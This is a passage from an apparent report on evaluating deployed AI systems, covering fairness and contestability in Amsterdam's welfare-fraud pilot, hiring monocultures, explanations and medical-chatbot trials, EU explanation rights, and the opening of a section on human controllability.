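The evidence explains the excess investigations fairly well. Over half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. A cut-off that suited the training data would therefore flag too many ordinary applicants, and Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would have solved this.

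A low cut-off does not explain why the model wrongly flagged different groups. At least four causes could have contributed:

- The reweighting may have been too strong for the new applicants. This could account for the change in nationality, but less directly for the change in sex, since the city reweighted only by nationality.
- The people who applied in mid-2023 may have differed from earlier applicants.
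- Investigators decided which flags were wrong, and the city admitted that such labels were open to interpretation. If investigators cleared women more readily than men, the model would seem to flag more women wrongly.
- Part of the difference may be chance. Suppose, for illustration, that the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 120 of the men. An excess of 22% would mean 146 women. If the true rates were equal, samples of this size would still differ at least that much about 8% of the time.

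The city could have separated some of these causes by leaving a random half of the applications to caseworkers, as in the Colorado trial. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two. The Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications, but gives no comparison of bias from that review. The pilot is therefore good evidence that a bias test on old applications did not predict what happened with new ones, but it does not show that the model was less fair than the caseworkers who took over again.

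Even these results cover only investigations. To judge what happened to applicants in the end, one would also need to know, for each group, how late payments arrived, how many people the city refused, and how many wrongful refusals it later corrected.

### Wrongful refusals that nobody appeals

Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses 10% of the qualified applicants in both group A and group B. In group A, 60% of these people appeal. In group B, only 20% do, perhaps because the refusal letter is in a language they read poorly. The appeal body corrects 80% of the wrongful refusals it hears, whichever group they come from. The shares of qualified applicants whose wrongful refusal stands are then

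A: 10% × (1 − 0.60 × 0.80) = 5.2%

B: 10% × (1 − 0.20 × 0.80) = 8.4%

Although the caseworkers and the appeal body treat the groups identically, a qualified applicant from B is still about 1.6 times as likely to end up without the benefit. Some obvious improvements don't reduce this gap much.

| Change | A: refusals that stand | B: refusals that stand | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
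| None | 5.2% | 8.4% | 3.2 |
| Appeal body corrects every wrongful refusal it hears | 4.0% | 8.0% | 4.0 |
| Caseworkers make half as many wrongful refusals | 2.6% | 4.2% | 1.6 |
| People in B appeal as often as people in A | 5.2% | 5.2% | 0 |
| Appeal body reviews every refusal automatically | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0 |

Improving the appeal body widens the gap, because group A uses it more. The improvement may still be worth making, since everyone is better off than before, but automatic review helps both groups more and closes the gap. Automatic review also costs more, because the office has to review the correct refusals too.

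Counting only the successful appeals in the office's records would be misleading. These amount to 4.8% of the qualified applicants in group A and 1.6% in group B, which would suggest that the office wrongly refuses group A three times as often. To find the real pattern, the office would have to re-examine a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

*Contestability* is how far people can get a decision about them examined and, if it is wrong, changed. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink et al., 2022) argues that designers should make AI systems responsive to human intervention throughout their life. It recommends features such as explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let the people affected or third parties scrutinise the system. One measure of contestability is the share of wrongful decisions that people get corrected. In the example, both groups have the same right to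 appeal, but this share is 48% in A and 16% in B, so the office is much less contestable for B.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was a failure of correction on a much larger scale. The national government used an algorithm to profile people for fraud risk. Over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families went into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. The false flags alone would not have put families in debt. In its December 2020 report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a Dutch parliamentary committee described how the tax authority demanded whole allowances back over small mistakes, and how the administrative courts upheld these demands for years when parents appealed. A fairer risk model would have spread the accusations more evenly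 among families, but it would not have changed the punishment.

People can also contest a system before anyone uses it. Amsterdam presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and advocates. The members persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 they asked it to abandon the experiment, which they called disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued. Procedural fairness requires giving people a say but not a veto, and the project's manager doubted that anything would have satisfied the council. The city's treatment of its elected councillors is harder to defend, because they learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

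### Decisions that affect later decisions

Uncorrected mistakes can influence the next model. If the benefits office retrains on its own records and treats every refusal that stands as correct, then for every 100 wrongful refusals in each group, the training data will wrongly label 52 applicants from group A and 84 from group B as unqualified. A model trained on these records would tend to be harder on group B, even though the caseworkers made no distinction between the groups.

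Uneven investigation can have a similar effect. Suppose 5% of both groups are unqualified, and the office investigates 100 of every 1,000 applicants from A but 200 of every 1,000 from B. It finds 5 unqualified people in A and 10 in B. If it labels everyone else as qualified, B looks twice as risky, and a model trained on these labels will lead the office to investigate B even more. If the office instead trains the model only on people it investigated, and it selected them at random within each group, both groups show the true rate of 5%. The feedback therefore depends on how the office labels people it never investigated.

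A decision can also change the person. Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied a lender whose loans affect borrowers' future credit scores. Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For someone who repays with probability *q*, the expected change is

75*q* − 150(1 − *q*) = 225*q* − 150

This is positive if *q* is above two-thirds. Suppose the lender gains 1 unit from each repaid loan and loses 4 from each default, so it profits only if *q* is above 0.8. It will refuse people whose *q* is between two-thirds and 0.8, even though a loan would help them on average.

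Now a regulator requires equal approval rates for two groups, and the lender lowers its cut-off for the poorer group. If the new cut-off is 0.75, the extra borrowers gain on average. If the lender has to lower it to 0.6, borrowers at the cut-off lose 15 points each on average, and the next lender will see a group with more defaults. Liu and colleagues prove that requiring equal approval rates can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Requiring equal approval rates among people who would repay can also have any of these effects. They also show that both rules are more likely to help if the lender underestimates how often a group repays.

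The model covers only one round of lending. It uses the credit score as a stand-in for people's welfare, though someone who needs the money for an operation might accept a lower score. Still, the model shows that a rule can make today's approvals more equal and leave the group it was meant to help worse off next year.

### Rejection by every organisation

An applicant can also face similar decisions from many organisations at once. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies and ten excellent candidates. If each company wrongly rejects the same two people, those two get no offers. If each wrongly rejects a different two, everyone gets at least one offer. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases, so auditing each company separately would not reveal the difference.

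Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this with a ratio. If organisation *i* fails a share *f*ᵢ of people, then

H = (share of people whom all *k* organisations fail) / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ)

The denominator is the share of people one would expect every organisation to fail if their failures were independent. H is 1 if they are independent and higher if the failures fall on the same people. In the example, H is 0.2 / 0.2³ = 25 if the three companies reject the same two candidates, and 0 if they reject different ones.

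One possible cause is *algorithmic monoculture*, a term that *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) uses for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In the 2022 experiments, models trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source. Building on a shared pre-trained model did not consistently have this effect, and in the image tests, models trained from scratch overlapped most in whom they failed.

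Commercial products also tend to fail on the same cases. Toups and colleagues compared three products for each of three tasks, on eleven datasets, and all three always failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, the products had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. With independent errors, all three would fail on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they failed on 12.9%, which gives an H of nearly 5. When one product improved, only 10% of its improvements were on cases that both others got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have improved on. Some recordings may be harder than others, which would raise H even if the products shared no components.

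The best evidence from real hiring comes from Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, who obtained records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers. All the employers used models from one company, pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games. The models recommended rejecting 41.8% of applications. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a rejection every time. If each rejection had been independent at the average rate, that share would have been about 0.02%. (The study's own baseline uses the rates for the positions concerned, and the observed share was above that too.)

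A likely reason is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so she in effect takes one test for all ten jobs. Still, when pymetrics ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52. But if applicants stuck to positions related to the ones they had actually applied for, they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

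Bommasani and colleagues suggest that this pattern may be distinctive of centralised algorithmic screening, because they found no excess of total rejections in an earlier study that sent fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since that study's researchers deliberately made their applicants equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and employers who judged ability well would often reject the same people, with or without algorithms.

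Language models raise the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated hiring and found that many more applicants got no interview at any firm when all firms used the same model than when they used different ones. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested whether different models also agree. They gave ten open models from different developers a vacancy and two invented applicants, and varied one applicant's name and graduation date to signal race, gender and age. They counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other applicant more than half the time.

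The exclusion rate was 5.6% for *base* models, which had only learned to predict text, and 17.3% for the same models after *post-training*, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. If each model had picked a favourite at random, the rate would have been about 1%. Most of the increase seems to reflect better judgement, since the post-trained models agreed more about whose skills and experience fitted the job. A weaker applicant should lose to the same rival every time, so the 17.3% rate doesn't measure unfairness. The difference by age is more troubling, because only the graduation date and the name varied. Exclusion averaged 20.1% for applicants over 40 and 14.5% for younger ones. In eight of the ten models, post-training shifted choices against older applicants.

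These models were small, with 14 to 35 billion parameters, and they all judged the same vacancy and the same two short profiles. Real employers want different things and may use larger models or human reviewers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion at all. If a hundred people compete for eighty jobs, twenty will be left without one however varied the screening is. More variety could still change who those twenty are and make it less likely that the same people miss out year after year.

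### Is this still an evaluation of AI?

Someone evaluating an AI system could fairly object that appeal rates, payslip rules and the number of jobs are matters of social policy, which she has neither the mandate nor the special knowledge to judge. Green concedes that his questions about which inequalities are unjust have no neutral and objective answers, and that anyone who acts on them will face political opponents.

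An evaluator who measures only the model still makes political choices. Amsterdam decided whose burden counted when it chose the false positive share over the false discovery rate. Depending on the measure, it could have called the same model biased against either group. Elisabeth IJmker, an Amsterdam councillor, said that politics comes in with questions such as what counts as bias, and that nobody can put those questions into a checkbox.

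An evaluator can report what happens to people and leave elected bodies to judge it. People with opposite views on welfare can both accept a finding that 5.2% of qualified applicants in one group and 8.4% in the other were wrongly refused and did not have the decision reversed, but they can't both accept the verdict that "the office is substantively unfair". An evaluator who builds that verdict into a score hides a political judgement in a number. She still has to choose which losses to count, so she should publish the list before the results are in.

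She can also separate what the AI system contributes from what would happen anyway. The payslip rule would exclude seasonal workers with any model or with none, so she can attribute that exclusion to the legislature. She can attribute the decision to use a model to look for fraud to the deployment. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised Amsterdam informally, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. The benefit law would have allowed either tool, and the city chose to build one for investigating applicants.

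## Comprehensibility to users and to people affected

People can object to a decision only if they can find out what is wrong with it. A refusal letter from the benefits office may give the true reason and still be useless to a tenant who doesn't know what "unexplained deposits" are or what she could send to explain them.

Comprehensibility depends on the person and the task. A deployment is comprehensible to someone, for a given task, to the extent that they can do the task correctly with the information, help and time it provides.

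People often treat one of four other properties as if it were comprehensibility:

- *Interpretability* is a property of the model: an expert can follow how it gets from its inputs to its output. A formula with eight weights is interpretable, but few applicants could use it to check a refusal.
- *Fidelity* is a property of an explanation: it matches what the model actually computed. A faithful list of forty factors may be too long for a caseworker to read.
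- *Disclosure* is something an organisation does. A city can publish its source code and leave every applicant as puzzled as before.
- *Felt understanding* is what people report about themselves, and they can be mistaken.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review written for an American defence research programme, lists four obstacles that the computer scientist Ed Felten identified. An algorithm may be secret, too complex for a layperson, unreasonable in how it uses information, or unjust. Disclosure removes only the secrecy, and a simpler explanation helps only with the complexity. An applicant who understands how an office reached its decision may still want to know what justifies it.

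### One refusal, four people

Suppose a tenant borrows 900 euros from her sister and deposits the money in her bank account. The model flags her application, and the software lists the factors that raised her score: deposits above declared income (70% of the increase), a recent change of address (20%) and household size (10%). The list accurately reflects how the model scored her. The caseworker refuses the application.

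| Person | Task | What she needs to know | Does the list of factors help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Decide whether the flag is wrong | Which deposit caused it, and that the model can't tell a loan from wages | Partly, because it directs her to the bank statement |
| Applicant | Get the refusal corrected | That the office took a loan for income, what would prove otherwise, and the deadline | Hardly at all |
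| Manager | Decide whether to change the cut-off or the staffing | How often caseworkers clear flags of this kind, and how long it takes them | No, because it concerns one case |
| Auditor | Find out whether the office wrongly refuses one group more often | Flags, decisions and later corrections for many applicants, by group | Only alongside many other cases |

A better letter to the applicant might read: "We counted 900 euros that you received on 3 March as income. If it was a loan, send us a signed note from the lender by 30 April." She can act on that, but the auditor learns nothing from it about the model's weights. If the office sent only letters like this one, nobody outside the office could tell that it used a model.

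Mueller and colleagues cite a 2016 psychology study that supports the general point, in which a learner's goals determined what counted as a good explanation. People also differ in how well they understand health information. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients, cites a survey published in 2006 in which 36% of American adults had basic health literacy or less. An office therefore needs to assess its comprehensibility separately for each role, because an average over the four roles would hide the applicant's problem.

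### Four ways to measure it

*Simulatability* is how well someone can predict the model's output. If a person guesses that the model will value a flat at *u* and it gives *m*, her error is |*m* − *u*|. This directly measures whether she knows how the model behaves, but she may predict its mistakes accurately without recognising them as mistakes.

*Error detection* is the share of the model's wrong outputs that she notices. It has to go together with a measure of *appropriate reliance*, because someone who rejected every output would detect every error. Suppose the model is right in a share *a* of cases, and she accepts a share *r* of its right recommendations and a share *w* of its wrong ones. If each decision has only two options, the share she gets right is

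*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

An explanation that helps her tell right from wrong raises *r* or lowers *w*. One that merely persuades her raises both.

For people affected by a decision, the relevant measure of comprehensibility is whether they can contest the decision successfully. But the share of wrongful decisions that an office corrects also depends on people's free time, their access to legal help and the appeal body. To isolate comprehension, a researcher could randomly assign people different versions of a letter about a decision with a known mistake, then count how many find the mistake and name evidence that would correct it.

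These measures can differ from what people report. Suppose caseworkers review 100 flagged applications, 80 flagged correctly and 20 from qualified applicants. The office then adds explanations to the flags.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' rating of their own understanding, out of 7 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Correct flags they accept, out of 80 | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong flags they notice, out of 20 | 12 | 6 |
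| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 82 | 82 |

A survey would show a clear success, and overall accuracy would be unchanged. But the number of qualified applicants refused has risen from 8 to 14, and the number of unqualified applicants paid has fallen from 10 to 4. A city that worries only about fraud might like this result. Still, the survey has poor construct validity as a measure of whether caseworkers can spot errors, because it measures confidence instead.

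### When explanations make errors harder to find

The numbers in that table are invented, but experiments have produced a similar pattern. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four randomised experiments in which 3,800 people predicted apartment prices with a model's help. In the first, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and participants either saw its weights or saw only its prediction. The researchers chose models and apartments so that, with one exception, the predictions were identical and only the presentation differed.

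People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. They did not follow its advice any more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have done better by adopting its price estimates. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Participants who could see the weights corrected this price less than those who could not, even though the weights showed the cause of the mistake.

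The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices closer to the American average. It did not happen in the third experiment, where participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less, but the difference essentially disappeared when a message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

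Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the likely cause is information overload, and that people overlooked the odd apartment because they were busy with the weights. The researchers had themselves used the weights to design the misleading apartments, which would have been much harder with a black box. Transparency therefore helped people looking for weaknesses in the model, even though it hindered those using it to price one apartment after another.

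Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations of single recommendations. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as people were, so that each could correct the other. Some participants saw the model's recommendation and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review or a short argument for an answer.

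On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. Together, with only the model's confidence score, they reached 89%. With an explanation of the model's preferred answer, they reached 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over the confidence score on any task. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the preferred answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

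Book reviews were an exception. When the model erred on them, people who saw explanations as well as the confidence score did 5% better than people who saw the score alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to human readers, who then learned to rely on it less. If that is right, explanations do the most harm on errors that people would struggle to find unaided.

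Participants' opinions again differed from their accuracy. On the beer-review task, 70% found the model's help useful when they saw explanations written by experts and the software added a counter-argument in uncertain cases, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. The gap was about as large on the other two tasks, but the participants who saw explanations were not significantly more accurate on any of the three.

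Neither study tested caseworkers. The participants were online workers doing short, unfamiliar tasks, and Bansal and colleagues told them after each answer whether it was correct. A caseworker rarely gets this feedback, so she has less chance to learn where a model goes wrong. But she knows benefit claims far better than these participants knew New York apartments. The experiments are a good reason to test an explanation on the people who will use it, but a much weaker basis for predicting any particular result in a benefits office.

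### Members of the public and medical chatbots

The gap between a model and its users can be much larger when users also have to supply the facts. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical situations, drawn from a set of ten, and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers in advance.

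The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three large language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites. They collected 600 responses for each group. They also gave the full descriptions directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
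|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

The control group chose a course of action about as well as the chatbot users did, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The models alone were far from perfect at choosing the right level of care, so the gap between the models alone and the people using them is much larger for diagnosis than for the choice of care, which matters more to a patient.

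On average across the three models, the chatbot mentioned at least one relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. Information was lost both before and after that point, since this rate was roughly 26 percentage points lower than when the models were given the full description, and at least 34 points higher than the rate in participants' answers.

Incomplete descriptions explain part of the first loss. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the opening message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Wording mattered too. Two people sent similar messages about symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the chatbot told the other to lie down in a dark room. In an interview with the radio station KIOS for *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice,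 studies warn* (2026), Bean said the first user had described "the worst headache I've ever had". Doctors learn to ask about such details, but a patient may not know they matter.

The second loss is a failure of comprehension in a narrower sense: participants were shown the right answer about two-thirds of the time but often could not recognise it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

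Tests without human participants did not predict these results. The models' scores on exam questions about the same conditions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

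### Do newer models fix this?

The trial collected its data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, OpenAI cited internal data and said the models behind ChatGPT had become significantly better at health questions. One of the trial's researchers answered this kind of objection in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, arguing that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

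The studies of newer systems measure something different, however. In one, which *CARE-Bench* cites, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for health questions. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have handled at home. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that in borderline cases, the odds that ChatGPT Health's advice would change were almost 12 times as high when a friend or relative in the case played down the symptoms, though the margin of error runs from about 4 to 37. Most of these changes were towards less urgent care.

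*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) disputes what such tests measure. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care, and the paper points out that whoever writes a case has already done much of this by choosing which facts to include and in what order. Forcing the model to answer with a single letter from A to D also seems to cause some of the errors. With more natural messages, accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points, and the models recognised the urgency of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, in every trial. The paper concludes only that a test's format affects its result and needs checking, not that natural conversation solves the problem.

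A model could make up for a patient's incomplete description by asking good questions. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) tested this on 60 difficult cases, giving resident physicians and language models up to 20 turns to question a simulated patient. The physicians diagnosed 48% of the cases correctly and the models 27%, and the physicians needed 40% fewer turns. The model that asked the fewest questions stopped after about five turns and was right 25% of the time.

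These results don't show how well people would do with the newest models, because the test of ChatGPT Health used prepared cases and *MedRoundsQA* used simulated patients. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients are a poor guide to real ones. Better models may well have reduced the losses in both directions, for instance by asking about the headache or putting the most likely condition first, but only a new trial with people could show by how much. Ethan Goh of Stanford University told CNA that participants in the 2024 trial were asking about invented illnesses, and people may describe their own symptoms differently.

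### Understanding that comes from people and procedures

Doctors don't expect patients to arrive with a complete, well-ordered description, so they take a history to get one. Much of diagnosis depends on that history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history agreed with the final one in 66 cases. A benefits office could do the same with a five-minute phone call in which a clerk asks about large deposits before the caseworker decides. The applicant would then learn before the decision that someone might mistake a loan from her sister for income, even though the model would be no more interpretable.

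Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, argues that transparency should come from the whole sociotechnical system, including colleagues who can explain what the AI does. He also notes that someone may trust an AI system because she trusts a colleague who does. This can save a newcomer months of trial and error, but it can also spread a mistaken belief through an office, such as the idea in the Avola study that software which "implements the law" cannot be biased.

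In *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) use the term *social transparency* for software that shows, next to a recommendation, who has dealt with similar recommendations before, what they did, when and why. In the benefits office, a caseworker who saw the flag about deposits might also see that two colleagues had cleared similar flags last month because the money was a family loan. An explanation of the model's weights would not include that information, because it concerns factors the model leaves out.

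The evidence for social transparency is still thin. Ehsan and colleagues interviewed 29 users and practitioners about an imagined sales tool. Such interviews are a good way to learn what people might want from the display, but they can't establish that it would improve decisions. The display could even make decisions worse. If the first few caseworkers accept a wrong flag, later ones will see a record of agreement and have less reason to check. An office could reduce this risk by also showing which earlier decisions were overturned on appeal.

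Training can help users understand a system without explanations of particular cases. The Colorado social workers in the trial by Grimon and Mills knew that the risk score did not use the new allegation, so they knew they had to judge the allegation themselves. They could learn this without knowing how the model weighted its inputs.

Procedures can also direct people's attention. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest having people make their own judgement before they see the model's, and warning them when a case is unusual. Their fourth experiment directly supports the warning. The evidence for judging first is weaker, because the third experiment, in which people judged first, also differed from the earlier ones in other ways.

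Using an explanation takes time. A caseworker with 40 files to close in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If checking a deposit requires a 15-minute phone call, she can't use the explanation on her screen, even if it is faithful, clear and well tested. The manager who sets the number of files therefore partly determines how comprehensible the office is to its staff.

### Legal tests

European law contains several duties to explain, and each specifies who the explanation is for and what it should help them do. Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". They must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations, the circumstances in which it may create risks, and how people can oversee it. In the benefits office, the software company owes this duty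 to the city, so the applicant receives nothing directly under it.

Article 86 gives people affected by decisions made with listed high-risk systems a right to clear and meaningful explanations from deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover safety components in critical infrastructure such as water, gas and road traffic. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists further exceptions where other European or national law restricts the right or provides otherwise.

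How useful this will be depends on what counts as "meaningful". The city might write: "Our software marked your application for review. A caseworker refused it because your income was above the limit." That describes the role of the AI system and arguably the main element of the decision, but the tenant wouldn't know that the office had counted her sister's loan. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the information must let people challenge the decision effectively. On that reading, the letter would have to mention the 900 euros.

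The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86, but the provider's duties under Article 13 now start only in December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits. Even if applicants can already demand an explanation, a city may not yet have the information it needs from its provider to give a good one.

Data-protection law already has a stricter test. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month (SCL, *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, 2025), based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court asked the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) what that phrase means.

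The CJEU ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, according to the judgment as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far changes to her personal data would have altered the result.

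This test combines fidelity with comprehensibility. "Actually applied" rules out a plausible story that had nothing to do with the score, and "intelligible" rules out a page of formulas. The court's suggestion about different data would help the tenant, because she would learn that the office would have paid her if it had not counted the 900 euros. It would help her less if she learned instead that the result would have changed had she lived at her address for two years longer, because that explanation would accurately describe the model's behaviour but give her no mistake to correct.

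Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that, under the ruling, a company that makes this objection must give the information to a court or supervisory authority to assess. A judge may therefore read details of the method that are never disclosed to the customer.

The GDPR right in this case covers fully automated decisions, which can include a score since the SCHUFA ruling. Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer takes *on the basis of* an AI system's output, so it can apply even when a caseworker makes a real choice. Both rights are framed in terms of what a person can do with an explanation, but neither requires the organisation to test whether people can do it, so a city could comply in good faith by sending a letter that most applicants misread.

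### Is reliability enough?

Most people can't explain how a lift or an antibiotic works, but they are right to use both. One could argue that AI users likewise need a system that works, and that effort spent making it comprehensible would be better spent making it accurate.

The experiments partly support this objection. Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had made people more accurate and found that, in nearly all of them, the model alone would have done better still. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the model 74.6%, and the model alone 87.0%. The participants who priced apartments would also have done better on typical apartments if they had copied the model. If tests under the conditions of use show that a model is clearly more accurate than its users, teaching them to second-guess it can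 do harm.

Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, made a related argument to KIOS. He encourages patients to use AI tools because care is expensive and hard to get, and he considers the tools' advice much better than nothing. He may be right about people who have no other source of advice. In the trial, though, the chatbots of 2024 offered no advantage over whatever people normally use at home.

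The trial also shows a limit of the objection. When the models had the full description, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. But a chatbot's accuracy depends on what its user thinks to mention, whereas a lift works equally well for passengers who know nothing about it. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) adds that a plausible but incomplete answer can do harm if it misses a warning sign or delays urgent care. To make such a system reliable, a developer must make it comprehensible enough for people to give it the right facts and recognise the right answer.

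Knowing a model's average reliability doesn't help users with the exceptions either. The model that valued extra bathrooms was accurate on ordinary apartments but badly wrong on unusual ones, and people with no model priced an unusual apartment better than people who had the model's help. A user who can't recognise when a case falls outside a model's competence has to rely on a colleague, an automatic warning or a rule that sends unusual cases to an expert. This can be sensible, but the overseer or the engineer who designed the warning then needs the understanding that the user lacks.

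The objection is weakest for people affected by decisions. If the benefits office decides 50,000 applications a year and gets 99% of them right, it makes 500 mistakes. The 49,500 correct decisions don't help the tenant with the loan, who needs to know which deposit the office misread and where to send her sister's note.

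## Human controllability: what it means for people to control a deployment

An applicant who has found the mistake in her refusal still needs someone in the benefits office who can correct it. If the software has made the same mistake in hundreds of files, someone must also be able to stop the software. So far in this report, controllability has meant that people can notice such problems and correct them in time. Mathematicians, engineers and philosophers define control in their own ways, and a deployment can meet some of their definitions but not others.

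### Control theory

In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, a system is *controllable* if suitable inputs can bring it from any state to any other in finite time. Rudolf Kalman introduced this definition around 1960, together with *observability*, which means that someone who knows a system's inputs and records its outputs can work out what state it was in.

Suppose the benefits office has two waiting lists, with 100 applicants from group A and 160 from group B. The manager can only order overtime, and each hour removes one applicant from each list. She can bring the lists down to 40 and 100, but she cannot change the gap of 60, so the office is not controllable in Kalman's sense.

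In general, a linear system with *n* state variables, whose next state is *Ax* + *Bu* for current state *x* and input *u*, is controllable if and only if the matrix [*B*, *AB*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*] has rank *n*. Here *n* is 2, *A* is the identity matrix, and *B* is the column (−1, −1), so the matrix has two identical columns and its rank is 1. If the manager could also move a clerk from A's list to B's, *B* would gain the column (1, −1), and she could reach any pair of lengths. But if her report gives only the total of 260 applicants, she can't tell 100 and 160 from 130 and 130, so she won't know that there is a gap to close. The office is then controllable but not observable.

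This definition is too strict for judging safety, because nobody needs to be able to put the office into every possible state, including one where it refuses everybody. It is also too lax, because "finite time" could be ten years and a suitable series of inputs only has to exist, even if nobody knows it or wants to use it. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), who apply control theory to safety management, accordingly treat controllability as one of four necessary conditions for successful control, along with a model of the system, observability, and a preference function, which ranks the possible outcomes.

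### Leveson's four conditions

Leveson gives a similar list in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Her controller can be a person, a machine or an organisation. Suppose the software in the benefits office sometimes suspends payments to tenants by mistake, and an overseer has the job of preventing this. She needs to meet four conditions:

- *Goal condition*: she has a goal, such as that no qualified tenant goes without her payment.
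- *Action condition*: she can affect the state of the system, for example by releasing a suspended payment.
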